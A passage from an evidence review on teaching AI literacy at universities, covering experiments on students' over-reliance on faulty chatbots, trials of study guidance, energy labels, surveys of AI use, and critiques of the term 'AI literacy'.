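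Their three experiments used problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others, with a confident explanation.

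In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on about half the problems, and when it was faulty they followed it about four times out of five. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

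"Surrender" is a strong word for this. More than half of the answers were wrong without any AI, and the faulty chatbot suggested the mistake that the problem invites, so some people who followed it would have given the same answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the four-in-five figure. Shaw and Nave also count any acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, so their measure doesn't separate people who never thought about the answer from those who did and were fooled. They acknowledge that deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible.

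Nobody in these experiments had a lesson about AI, but the third tested incentives and feedback, which a teacher could adapt. Of 450 people recruited online, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Both kinds of mistake were therefore less common in the first group, which did not happen in Estonia.

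The next table puts the Estonian, Johns Hopkins and Wharton results on the same scale. Its last column shows the share of good decisions each group would make if half the suggestions were wrong.

| Study and group | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, short text | 56% | 19% | 63% |
| Puppart and Aru, full text | 49% | 37% | 57% |
| Zheng and colleagues, no lesson | 54% | 38% | 54% |
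| Shaw and Nave, no payment or feedback | 80% | 12% | 54% |
| Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback | 58% | 8% | 67% |

The groups in different studies are only roughly comparable. For example, Shaw and Nave's figures cover only the problems on which people chose to consult the chatbot, while the Estonian students saw a suggestion every time. Comparisons within each study are more informative. Over-reliance fell in both experiments, but under-reliance fell only with payment and feedback.

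### Why do the results differ?

None of these studies compared reading with practice as a way of learning to catch errors. The French pupils practised and the Estonian students read, but the difference in their results may not be due to practice, because the studies also differed in the pupils' ages, the length of the lesson, how researchers formed the groups and what they measured. Only Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned students to read or practise with the same material. Students who practised scored 12 points higher straight afterwards and 9 points higher six weeks later, but they were scored on the quality of a prompt.

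The length of a lesson explains less than one might expect. The text that worked in 2023 took five minutes, and the one that failed in Estonia took about four. In Toronto, the differences between the groups remained after Xiao and colleagues adjusted for the time each student spent, and time did not predict how much students retained. This adjustment is weaker evidence than an experiment because students chose how long to spend. A researcher could settle the question by giving some students 20 minutes of practice and others two hours of the same kind.

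Subject knowledge is probably more important than either. In the data analysis course, technical experience predicted how well students did on the long assignments, while their familiarity with AI did not. The Estonian students who rejected a wrong solution could seldom find the right one. These findings fit Gogovi's argument that plausible errors are hard to see without deep knowledge of a field. They are only correlations, though, and students with more technical experience may differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy this kind of work. To test this, researchers could teach some students about the subject and others about AI for the same number of hours, then see which group catches more mistakes.

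Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment, which had 485 participants. People given 30 seconds for each problem followed the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than people with no limit (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%). But the deadline did make them worse at the problems, and across the three experiments, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one. Time pressure cannot explain the Estonian result, because those students had no time limit. It may still matter for a student rushing to finish an essay, who has no time to look up 20 references.

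Motivation and feedback have the best experimental support, but Shaw and Nave gave people both at once, so it is unclear which helped. Feedback would be more useful in a course, because students would learn which answers they had misjudged, not just that a chatbot is sometimes wrong. An instructor could have students accept or reject a series of chatbot answers and tell them after each one whether it was correct. People in the experiment received feedback throughout, so nobody knows yet whether the benefit would last once it stopped.

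### How can a university tell whether a lesson worked?

Many evaluations only ask students how much they know about AI or what they think of it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through training, and 133 others did not. Afterwards the first group rated their AI literacy higher than the second did (55.2 against 51.4), even on an item about choosing a tool to program an AI. The activity may well have taught them a good deal, but these ratings cannot show that, because people who have just finished a lesson have an obvious reason to say they know more.

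Other questionnaires measure students' values. In a survey in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (2026), students say how important they think it is to check AI output against trusted sources. Hardly any student would call this unimportant, and a student who calls it very important may still never do it.

Self-ratings have been a poor guide to behaviour in studies that compared the two. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI had practically no correlation with their scores on the science problems (r = 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). In Puppart and Aru's Estonian experiment, readers of the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but made slightly fewer good decisions. Self-ratings were somewhat more accurate in the Toronto study, where students who gained more confidence also tended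 to gain more skill, but the correlation was only 0.31.

Some tests measure knowledge directly. In 2023, Marie Hornberger, Arne Bewersdorff and Claudia Nerdel of the Technical University of Munich published a test of university students' knowledge of AI in general. It is based on Long and Magerko's competencies and is almost entirely multiple-choice. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT), by Yueqiao Jin and colleagues at Monash University in Australia, has 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. In a trial with 355 students, GLAT scores predicted performance on tasks with a chatbot better than students' ratings of their own skill did. Tests like these can show that a student knows what a hallucination is, but not whether she would notice one in the middle of an assignment.

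To measure that, researchers have to show students errors without announcing them, which is difficult. The lessons in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), a study of Greek school pupils, used questions that the researcher knew ChatGPT would get wrong. Pupils saw examples of the errors, put the questions to the chatbot themselves and then looked up the right answers. The exercise is sensible, but it doesn't measure whether pupils can detect errors, because they knew the answers were wrong. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that secretly rewrote a chatbot's answers to make them fluent but false. It did so only when a child had given the chatbot unclear or inconsistent instructions, so children who wrote better instructions saw fewer errors. The number of errors each child caught would therefore be a misleading measure of their ability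 to detect them.

The two fractions also suit puzzles better than essays. A puzzle has one right answer, and a student either accepts it or doesn't. A paragraph of an essay may contain a true claim, a real source that doesn't support it and a weak argument, and the student may keep half of it and rewrite the rest. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* argues that generative AI breaks the assumptions behind the older measures, and its authors knew of no validated instrument for reliance in academic writing before they developed their own. For now, a researcher could plant a known number of false claims and invented references in a draft, then count how many of them each student removes and how many sound claims and references the student removes too.

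A good trial would also need far more students than most of these studies had. If scores vary as much as they did in Estonia, detecting a ten-point fall in over-reliance would take roughly 130 students in each group, about seven times as many as Puppart and Aru had. One large first-year course could supply them. The Toronto course had 1,024 students, and its instructors fitted the lesson into an existing lab assignment and the follow-up test into the final exam. They could have added a page of chatbot answers, some wrong, and asked students to mark the mistakes.

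## Does instruction change how much, and for what, students use AI?

Teaching may change how students use AI even if it doesn't help them find its errors. They might use it more or less often, use it for different things, or give it up. Students who change what they use AI for don't always use it less. A student who stops asking a chatbot to draft her essays and instead has it quiz her every evening uses AI more than before and probably learns more.

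In the best trial so far, advice on studying with AI raised students' marks and slightly increased their self-reported use of it. Information about energy use can change which model people choose. There is little evidence that any lesson reduces how much students use AI overall. Many studies rely on students' own reports of their use, which are weaker evidence than recorded behaviour.

### Advice on studying with an AI assistant

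*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials in a compulsory econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. All students had free access to an assistant that Gallegos built inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. Before the midterm, a random third of students received three messages encouraging them to try it. Before the final exam, a new random half received three emails on how to learn with it. These emails advised students to have the assistant work through problems step by step like a tutor, supplied prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and told students to verify the answers.

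| | Encouragement, before the midterm | Guidance, before the final |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 303 | 289 |
| Said they had used the assistant | 51% without messages, 11 points more with them | 49% without emails, 11 points more with them |
| Times used | 1.8, rising by 1.2 | 2.9, rising by 1.2 |
| Usefulness out of 10 | 3.7, no clear change | 3.9, rising by 1.4 |
| Exam score out of 100 | 40.9, no clear change | 54.2, rising by 3.5 |

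Encouragement and guidance raised reported use by the same amount, but only guidance clearly improved exam results. It raised final grades by 0.22 standard deviations and the share of students who passed the exam from 65% to 77%. The business students' exam had both open and multiple-choice questions, and their gain came almost entirely from the open ones, which required structured reasoning. Gallegos concludes that learning depends more on how students use an assistant than on whether they adopt one.

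That is plausible, but the contrast between the trials is less sharp than it looks. The midterm result is compatible with effects from a loss of 0.17 standard deviations to a gain of 0.28, a range that includes the gain from guidance. Students may also have taken advice more seriously before the final, since they had to pass the course to enter the master's stage of their degree. The emails may also have improved revision that didn't involve AI, since students can work through practice questions on paper.

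The evidence that students used the assistant differently is weaker. Gallegos had no record of their conversations and relied on a questionnaire stapled to the exam. The share who described their use as strongly tutor-like rose from 62% to 73%. But only 49% of the comparison group said they had used the assistant at all, so some students apparently described using it when they never had, perhaps because they were thinking of ChatGPT in general. The marks came from university records and are better evidence that the emails did some good.

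Emailed guidance didn't reduce students' use of other AI tools. About 95% studied with ChatGPT, Gemini or something similar, with or without the emails. But students who got the emails rated the course readings as less useful than other students did, so the assistant may have replaced some reading.

### A five-hour course on using ChatGPT critically

Bravo-Duarte, Villajos and Soriano (2026), in *FOURCHAT*, tested a five-hour course, spread over seven days, at a Spanish university in autumn 2023. It covered prompts, legal and ethical questions, and many examples of ChatGPT's errors and biases. Students also asked ChatGPT for scientific references on a topic from their own subject and checked whether the papers existed. A lottery decided which classes took the course straight away. The others searched for academic information instead and took the course after the study. The analysis covers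 111 students who took the course and 39 who had not yet taken it.

On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in ChatGPT fell from 3.36 to 3.01 among students who took the course and from 3.28 to 3.04 in the comparison group. The difference between these two falls could easily be due to chance. Reported checking of ChatGPT's answers rose from 3.01 to 3.16 among students who took the course and fell from 3.36 to 3.02 in the comparison group. Bravo-Duarte and colleagues count this as a success, but about two thirds of the difference comes from the fall in the comparison group. The difference is also statistically significant only because they tested for a change in one direction. The lottery assigned whole classes, and the students in the comparison group were two years older on average, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

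Bravo-Duarte and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire alarmed the comparison group, who then used ChatGPT less and so had less to check. This could be true, but they did not ask how often students used ChatGPT, so their results can't show whether the course changed the amount of use. Each result on trust or checking also comes from a single self-report question.

### Do people who know more about AI use it less?

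In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. They attribute this to a sense that AI is magical, which is stronger in people who don't know how it works. An instructor might conclude that explaining language models to students will make them use chatbots less.

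The correlation between knowledge of AI and willingness to use it doesn't show that instruction changes use. People who know a lot about AI tend to differ from others in education and occupation, and either could affect how willing they are to use it. They may have gained their knowledge over years of study or work, which a two-hour lesson can't reproduce. A lesson may also both reduce use, by making AI seem less magical, and increase it, by showing students how to get more out of it. In Chile, the students who received advice reported using the assistant more.

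*Environmental Awareness and Perceived Responsibility Regarding Generative AI*, a survey of undergraduates at Kyungdong University Global in South Korea, reports the opposite correlation, with frequent users more aware of AI's environmental impact. People who use a product every day are more likely to come across news about it, so this doesn't show that teaching students about the environment makes them use AI more.

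### Telling people about energy and carbon

Most experiments on AI's costs concern energy or carbon, and they usually put the information in the software instead of teaching it in a class. An energy label had the largest effect. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 British adults chose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Of the people who saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model. Others also saw energy grades like those on European fridges, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one, and 39.3% of them chose the three-star model.

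This recorded choice is stronger evidence than a stated intention. But the participants were online workers who earned £1 for about ten minutes and had little to lose from a poor answer. A student with an essay due tomorrow has more reason to choose five stars. The label might also lose its effect over time, because people who chose the "efficient" option were less satisfied with it, even though Klesel and Messer had secretly connected both options to the same model.

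People who chose the efficient model sent about as many prompts as those who chose the other model, but the test was far too weak to rule out a difference. Klesel and Messer also made this comparison only among people who had seen the label. Their results show that labels can make people choose a different model, but not whether labels make people use AI less.

Students are less willing to save carbon the longer they have to wait for an answer. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, gave 89 computing students in the United States a chatbot with five "eco modes", each slower and less carbon-intensive than the last. An answer that normally took ten seconds would have taken about 19 in the fastest eco mode and 103 in the slowest. Students chose the lower-carbon option in about 45% of interactions when the delay was shortest and in under 5% when it was longest. Students with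 strong environmental values were more willing to wait at first, but they too gave up as the delays grew. All the students made these choices during an ethics course, with teaching assistants on hand, and might have been less patient at home.

*From Awareness to Action?* (Andersen, Herklotz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an AI learning platform to compare students who saw real-time feedback on resource consumption with students who didn't. The feedback group had lower emissions and used fewer tokens per prompt. This is good evidence that information can change behaviour, but fewer tokens per prompt doesn't necessarily mean less use. If a student's prompts each took 15% fewer tokens but she sent 20% more of them, her total token use would rise by 2%.

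Only one of these experiments, *GPTFootprint* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025), followed students' ordinary use of ChatGPT. Nine college students installed a browser extension that displayed the energy and water their queries used and interrupted them after every seven queries to suggest a break. After a week, all nine reported being more aware of their impact, but their total number of queries had risen by 18.6%. Four students had sent fewer queries, four had sent more, and one had sent the same number. With so few people and no comparison group, a single student's writing deadline could account for the rise.

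Several students said they felt guilty, but one described the experience as "Not upsetting enough to swear off ChatGPT altogether", and others thought, with some justification, that their own use contributed little to the total. Some of the guilt also came from the extension's outdated assumption that each query uses 2.9 Wh.

Extra effort may discourage use more than information does. *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows* (Lundeberg, 2026) describes an experiment on image generation led by Cheng Chen at Oregon State University. Messages about the environment increased users' trust in the system but generally didn't change how responsibly they intended to use AI. Making them search for existing images and specify what they wanted did change their intentions. An instructor could similarly have students write down what they need and look for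 it elsewhere before opening a chatbot. But Chen's team measured intentions, and students may not act on theirs.

### A course on AI's wider effects

Lessons on AI's harms can raise students' scores on the subject, though the evidence is weak. Siddharth, Prince and colleagues (*'The World of AI'*, 2025) taught 168 first-year engineering students at Plaksha University in India about AI's effects on the planet, society and the workplace, in two one-hour classes a week for 14 weeks. On a ten-point scale, scores rose from 6.2 to 8.7 for understanding how AI contributes to a problem, and from 5.9 to 8.5 for responsibility and safeguards.

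The scores from before the course came from a survey that students answered individually, while the later scores were marks for group presentations. The survey asked about the energy used by data centres, but a group could present on jobs and receive a high mark without mentioning energy. The survey's answer key was also doubtful, since it equated the energy use of data centres with that of global aviation, although aviation uses several times more. Siddharth and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group. They also did not measure how often students used AI, which models they chose, or whether anyone stopped, so the course may have changed students' knowledge without changing their use of AI.

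### Labour and copyright

There appears to be no comparable experiment on whether students change how much they use AI after learning what the people who label and rate data earn, or what some of them have to read. The effects of teaching about copyright also seem untested.

Energy is easier to study because a user who cares about it can choose a smaller model. A student who objects to what a contractor pays in Nairobi has no labels to compare, and often can't find out which chatbots its workers helped to make. To act on her objection through her own use, she has to use AI less or give it up, which is a much bigger sacrifice than accepting a three-star model. The energy experiments may therefore overstate how much lessons about labour would change students' use of AI, although students may care more about working conditions than about carbon emissions.

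A university could test whether instruction changes students' AI use by giving some sections of a large course a reading about data workers and other sections a reading of the same length on an unrelated topic. With students' consent, it could then compare how much each group used the campus chatbot over the rest of the term.

### Concern and heavy use at MIT

Surveys at MIT suggest that concern about AI's costs often coexists with heavy use. The committee's own survey in spring 2026 received 1,632 responses from students and instructors, a response rate of 12%. Of the students who answered, 46% used ChatGPT often or very often. The committee reports that hallucinations, ethics and environmental impact each concerned many respondents, but its text gives no percentages. With a response rate this low, people with strong opinions about AI are probably overrepresented.

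A quality-of-life survey that spring also found that 46% of undergraduates used generative AI often or very often. It had about 8,200 respondents, though MIT's report doesn't give a response rate. Only 23% of all respondents were optimistic about the technology, and more undergraduates said AI made them feel replaceable (40%) than capable (34%).

A survey by MIT's student newspaper in autumn 2025 shows that many of the same students are both heavy users and worried about their own dependence, which the figures above don't prove on their own. Of the 659 undergraduates who responded, 46% used language models daily and 90% were somewhat or very concerned about relying on them too much. Since only 10% were unconcerned, at least 36% must have been both concerned and daily users, which is nearly four in five of the daily users.

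### Do any students give up AI?

Researchers have hardly studied whether courses lead students to give up AI. Few students in surveys avoid it completely. In Stephenson and Armstrong's British poll, 23% of undergraduates said AI's environmental impact put them off. But nearly all the undergraduates polled used AI, so most of that 23% must still use it, though perhaps less than they otherwise would.

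Some students refuse AI on principle, such as the Californian student who used his university account only once. But a student may hold such views before taking any course, and a one-time survey can't show what caused them. Lessons on AI's costs can also fail to deter students from using it, as with the students in Burns's class who started using Perplexity.

Students may also stop using AI for one purpose but not for others. A student who no longer uses it for essays but still uses it to fix code would count as a user in nearly every survey. To detect such changes, researchers would have to ask students about particular tasks before a course and again some months later, and ask the same of students who took a different course.

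### The cost to students' own learning

Another reason many courses give for restraint is that students who let AI do their work may learn less. Students already worry about this. In the committee's survey at MIT, 79 of the 163 people who wrote in a concern that wasn't on the list named the effect on learning and thinking.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, ran an experiment with 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university. Each had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT however they liked, and Barcaui told the others not to use AI. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right, compared with 68.5% for the others. They also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8, but adjusting for preparation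 time removed less than half of the gap in scores.

Barcaui concludes that ChatGPT weakened students' long-term memory of the material because it spared them the effort that makes knowledge last. The trial only partly supports this. Students were not tested right after the presentations, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less rather than forgotten more. Each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them, so many questions covered topics the student had not prepared. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the group without ChatGPT had avoided AI.

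In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in a larger experiment, and a way to prevent most of it. They studied nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

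The Chilean results don't contradict these findings. All of Gallegos's students had access to AI, and the trial compared those who received advice with those who didn't. Without a group that had no AI, the trial can't show whether the guidance produced extra learning or only prevented some of the loss that careless use would have caused.

There is little direct evidence on whether telling students about such losses changes how they study. In the Brazilian trial, Barcaui gave the ChatGPT group a short notice telling them to verify claims and avoid copying text, but it didn't warn them that they might learn less. Awareness alone is not enough for many students, since most of the daily users in the MIT newspaper's survey were already worried about over-reliance. Students told MIT's committee that they were most tempted to hand their thinking to AI when they feared missing a deadline, and a warning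 doesn't give them more time. The Chilean emails at least suggested other uses for the chatbot and included prompts for practice questions that students could use the same evening.

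## Is literacy the right word, and can the teaching be impartial?

Some people object to AI literacy for reasons that testing a lesson could not settle. Historians of reading and writing think the name encourages false hopes. Other critics say the subject has no content of its own, or that it mainly helps companies sell software. Some people who like AI complain that courses dwell too much on ethics or teach students to condemn the technology.

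### The literacy myth

Harvey Graff, a historian at Ohio State University, has argued since 1979 that people expect too much of reading and writing. He uses the term "literacy myth" for the belief that literacy by itself brings prosperity, democracy, clearer thinking and a better place in society. In *Contradictions without Dialectics*, Graff and Kamperman describe a myth as a partial truth, because a belief with no truth in it would not spread.

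The dispute is over the words "by itself". Graff and Duffy, in *The Literacy Myth*, cite research on early industrial England, where industry grew even though literacy fell among textile, metal and transport workers in the late eighteenth century. Their jobs required little reading, and factories employed children who might otherwise have been at school. Graff and Duffy also cite Deborah Brandt's research on the twentieth-century United States, where the reading and writing skills that farmers, teachers and others had learned early in the century later lost much of their value because technology and workplaces changed. A student's skill at prompting this year's chatbots could likewise lose much of its value before she graduates.

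The myth can also lead people to blame those who don't benefit. As Proctor and Rish (2024) describe the reasoning in *The Song Need Not Remain the Same*, if literacy lets anyone succeed and schools give it to everyone, then people who still don't succeed must be at fault. A graduate whose profession has stopped hiring beginners might likewise hear that she should have worked harder on her AI skills.

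In 2026 Graff and Sean Kamperman of the University of Kansas applied the idea to AI literacy in the magazine *Change*. According to KU News' *Higher education needs ‘AI literacy’ when integrating such technology, article argues*, they think AI literacy programmes tend to promote the myths that using generative AI effectively is a foundational skill that is simple to acquire, and that AI literacy is a sure path to economic security. The word "foundational" is easy to find, as in Times Higher Education's *Make AI literacy a foundational element of your course design* (2026), but a skill can be foundational without being easy to acquire.

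Kamperman and Graff would rather teach "AI and literacy", which keeps reading and writing at the centre and draws on the history of earlier writing technologies. Kamperman points out that in the past lecturers seldom explained why they set a literary essay or a scientific paper. Now they have to, because a chatbot can produce either. For example, students might summarise a difficult article, read a chatbot's summary of it, and discuss what they understood only because they had done the work themselves.

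That is a good way to teach writing, but it is too narrow to replace AI literacy. Students also use AI for code, statistics and images, and a course on reading and writing would have little reason to cover what data workers earn or how much energy an agent uses. The complaint about false promises is easier to answer, because a university can stop promising secure jobs and still teach students that chatbots invent citations. Graff and Kamperman don't object to lessons of that kind. In their earlier article, they called for workshops on "critical AI literacy" for teachers and administrators. They also criticised blanket advice against drafting with AI, which they thought would do many students, including some with disabilities, more harm than good.

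Proctor and Rish keep the word but prefer the plural, "AI literacies", because people use AI for such different purposes. A pupil writing an essay for a teacher and a cleric writing a sermon may use the same chatbot for different tasks, and AI may not be the most important part of either. They note that it would be odd to name the skill of taking standardised tests after the pencil. The plural is a useful reminder that a lesson for one group may not suit another, but it doesn't help an instructor decide what to teach.

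### Does AI literacy have any content of its own?

Hendrick, in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, argues that the term has no meaning. He takes a 2025 draft definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and assigns its parts to older subjects. Technical knowledge of AI belongs to mathematics, statistics and computer science. Creating things with AI takes knowledge of whatever the student is creating, such as composition for an essay or visual design for a poster. The remaining part is "future-ready attitudes", which he thinks nobody can teach or assess.

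Hendrick relies on the psychologist Daniel Willingham, who argues that critical thinking depends on knowledge of the subject, so people can't learn it once as a general skill and apply it to anything. To judge an argument about climate policy, for example, a person has to know something about climate, economics and politics. An instructor who tells students to "evaluate the chatbot's answer critically" may therefore be asking for something they can't yet do. The studies of how students catch errors give this some support.

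But Willingham's position, as Hendrick quotes it, allows for general teaching. He also says that people can learn strategies that make critical thinking more likely, although carrying them out takes knowledge and practice. Looking up every reference is one such strategy. A student can discover that a paper doesn't exist without knowing any chemistry, but she needs chemistry to notice that a real paper describes a different reaction from the one in the chatbot's answer. Even a chemistry professor may not know that a chatbot asked to justify a wrong answer will often invent further support for it.

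The objection that AI literacy borrows from other subjects is also weak, since public health borrows from medicine, statistics and sociology and is still worth teaching. Few history students will meet next-word prediction, data provenance or the energy use of agents anywhere else in their degree. Hendrick himself offers a list that an instructor could turn into a syllabus. He wants students to understand probability and prediction, how training data shapes a model's output, and what the systems can and cannot do, and to practise using that knowledge.

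Hendrick's most useful criticism is of workshops in which students discuss the ethics of AI before they understand how it works. Students can sympathise with raters without knowing what raters do, for instance, but they can't say what would change if a company paid them more or replaced them with a model. His argument is strong against a free-standing course in "evaluating AI", but much weaker against lessons on how models work and who makes them.

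### Do the programmes serve the companies that sell AI?

In *"AI Literacy" and the Pedagogy of the Oppressor*, Watters treats the word "literacy" as a sales technique. Schools already exist partly to teach literacy, so a company that attaches the word to its product meets less resistance than one that offers "job training". She thinks schools often get job training anyway, frequently in one piece of software whose maker has paid for the programme.

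Companies sponsored literacy campaigns before generative AI chatbots became popular. Graff's *The New Literacy Studies and the Resurgent Literacy Myth* describes a full-page advertisement in the New York Times in August 2021 for "FL4ALL", a financial literacy campaign run by banks and other financial institutions that never defined financial literacy. People benefit from understanding interest rates, whoever teaches them. But a bank has little reason to teach customers when to avoid borrowing, just as an AI company has little reason to teach students when to avoid its chatbot.

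Recent contracts show how closely universities and vendors now work together. The University of California is buying ChatGPT Edu, the university version of ChatGPT, for all its students and faculty under a $1.2 million agreement with OpenAI (LAist, *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT*, 2026). Faculty members called the deal "unwise". UNSW Sydney in Australia is providing the same product to more than 80,000 students and staff (Smith, *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, 2026).

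Both contracts are for a tool, and a university that buys ChatGPT can still have its own staff teach students about ChatGPT's faults. The conflict of interest is greater when the vendor also writes the lessons. In *AI Literacy without power analysis is just compliance training*, Belshaw quotes an example from James O'Hagan, who finished all five certification courses offered by MagicSchool AI, which makes tools for schools, in under 15 minutes without logging in to the product. This shows that the certificates meant very little, but not that the courses were biased.

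McInnes (2026), in *Surveillance, Tyranny, and Technocratic Colonialism*, suspects that universities' own ethical guidance can help vendors. He is writing about academics who design courses with AI, but his argument also applies to literacy courses. Guidelines that nobody enforces may make the spread of AI look responsible without restraining it. One of his examples is UNSW, whose published AI frameworks concentrate on technical competence, ethical use and academic integrity and do not mention Indigenous knowledge. UNSW's later purchase of a chatbot for 80,000 people fits his account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the university wanted both the guidelines and the chatbot.

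Some critics go further than their evidence allows. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that the main frameworks train students to be careful consumers of AI but leave out any role in governing it. They attribute this to the interests of the institutions that write the curricula, which they say are typically the ones that create AI systems. Yet their four examples come from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, none of which sells chatbots. They also acknowledge that Penn State's framework covers equity, labour and democracy. Governments and universities have their own reasons to want productive, employable graduates, and those reasons could produce the same emphasis without vendor influence.

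In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues compare the AI industry's influence on universities with that of the tobacco and petroleum industries. Petroleum is the closer comparison, because people got real benefits from the product while its makers had a reason to play down the harm.

### Is it wrong to assume that students will use AI?

Kamperman told KU News that many programmes teach some basics, occasionally mention limitations and add a perfunctory discussion of ethics, but that "use is nearly always assumed". Some frameworks go further. Steinbrueck points out in *Are you AI literate?* that the framework linked to the OECD lists among its attitudes the belief that AI "can be a powerful tool for creating positive change". An instructor can show students evidence for that statement and let them judge it, but making the belief a learning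 outcome is advocacy.

Defenders reply that students use AI whatever their teachers assume. The University of Missouri–Kansas City's *Critical AI Literacies for Higher Education* states that AI becomes part of a course whether or not the instructor includes it. Laufenberg (2026) writes in *Times Higher Education* that nearly 80% of Australian students use generative AI in some form, and calls such figures a "mandate" for universities to move from prohibition to literacy.

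The figures are a good reason to teach students about AI, but they don't show that every student should use it. Nearly all students also use social media, and a course could explain how it works without requiring anyone to open an account. An instructor who assumes that most of the class uses chatbots has reason to explain invented citations in the first week, but setting homework that nobody can do without a chatbot makes sense only if everyone ought to use one.

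Fairness is also a reason for universities to buy the tools. Smith notes that without a university licence, access to the best systems depends on which students can afford a subscription. He worries, however, about dependence on one supplier, because a university that changes vendor has to undo everything it has built around the old one. Instructors can avoid adding to the problem by using two or three models in class. Students then learn which errors the models share and don't mistake knowing one company's menus for knowing about AI.

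### Do courses overdo the ethics?

In *AI Literacy*, the education researcher Punya Mishra (2024) argues that frameworks for AI literacy contain too much ethics. He compares AI with print and says nobody's definition of being able to read includes the ethics of publishing or a rule against hurting people with books. He suggests that ethics attracts people who don't understand the technology well, because they can discuss it without technical knowledge. He also likens the emphasis on ethics to earlier panics about new media, such as the 1950s American campaign against comic books.

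Mishra prefers a 1995 definition of literacy, "the ability to consciously subvert signs". He takes this to mean that students should understand an AI system well enough to redirect it to their own purposes, for example by combining tools or using a language model in a way its makers didn't expect. He fears that teaching built on ethical restrictions will produce cautious users instead of creative ones.

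He considers AI's environmental impact and biases critically important, but would teach them as part of a broad education, separately from literacy. A university that followed his advice could teach almost the same lessons as one that followed the Rutgers guide, under different headings. The danger is that a topic left to "a broad education" may not be assigned to any particular course, so nobody teaches it.

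The separation is also harder than the comparison with print suggests, because the facts that raise ethical questions often explain how a model behaves. The contents of the training data help explain why a chatbot is weaker in some languages than in others, and they also show whose work the company took. The instructions that raters follow affect both their working day and the chatbot's tendency to agree with users. An instructor who left out the ethical discussion would save a few minutes but would still have to teach the same facts.

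If anything, skill with tools is crowding out ethics in most courses. Hull, Register and colleagues (2025) describe a "dangerous literacy gap", in which operating AI tools overshadows critical and ethical understanding. The courses and proposals compared earlier fit their description better than Mishra's, since all of them teach students to check AI's output but only one covers data work.

### Do critical courses teach a verdict?

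Critics of AI sometimes understate what it can do. Higdon (2026), in *Big Tech Is Turning Your Kids Into Idiots*, describes AI as a collection of "unintelligent" language models that predict patterns in text and routinely produce biased and false information. He published this on 1 December 2026, eleven days after Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the language model Claude. Language models do predict text and make errors. But a student taught only this would not know that they can also do original mathematics, and might stop trusting the teacher after finding out.

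Some opponents of the industry share this concern. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix agrees that there is plenty of hype but considers it "dangerously inadequate" to dismiss AI as a bubble or a con. Critics who want to protect workers have reason to take AI's abilities seriously, since a tool that did nothing well would not threaten many jobs for long.

Other courses may get the facts right but start from a conclusion. The introduction to Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, a research project in the Netherlands, states that people are using AI to hollow out public institutions, worsen inequality and climate change, exploit workers and deskill several professions. Researchers are entitled to state their position, but if an instructor opened a compulsory course with the same list, students who disagreed would be arguing with the person who marks their work. The list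 also mixes harms that researchers have measured, such as low pay for data workers, with broad claims that are much harder to establish.

Many critical educators would answer that no teaching is neutral. Belshaw says that anyone who defines literacy is making a "power move", because the definition settles what counts as literate behaviour. He is right that a course with no lesson on costs also takes a position, since it treats them as unimportant. But an instructor who must choose topics can still report the evidence on each accurately, including evidence against her own view.

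### How to teach contested costs fairly

Classes often mix three kinds of question that are better kept separate. How much energy a request uses is a question of fact. Whether that is too much for the benefit is a question of value, and whether to send fewer requests, vote differently or press the university for cleaner electricity is a question of what to do. Two students can agree on Google's figure for a Gemini request and still disagree about the other two questions, but they can't argue usefully about them if one student is still using a figure from 2023.

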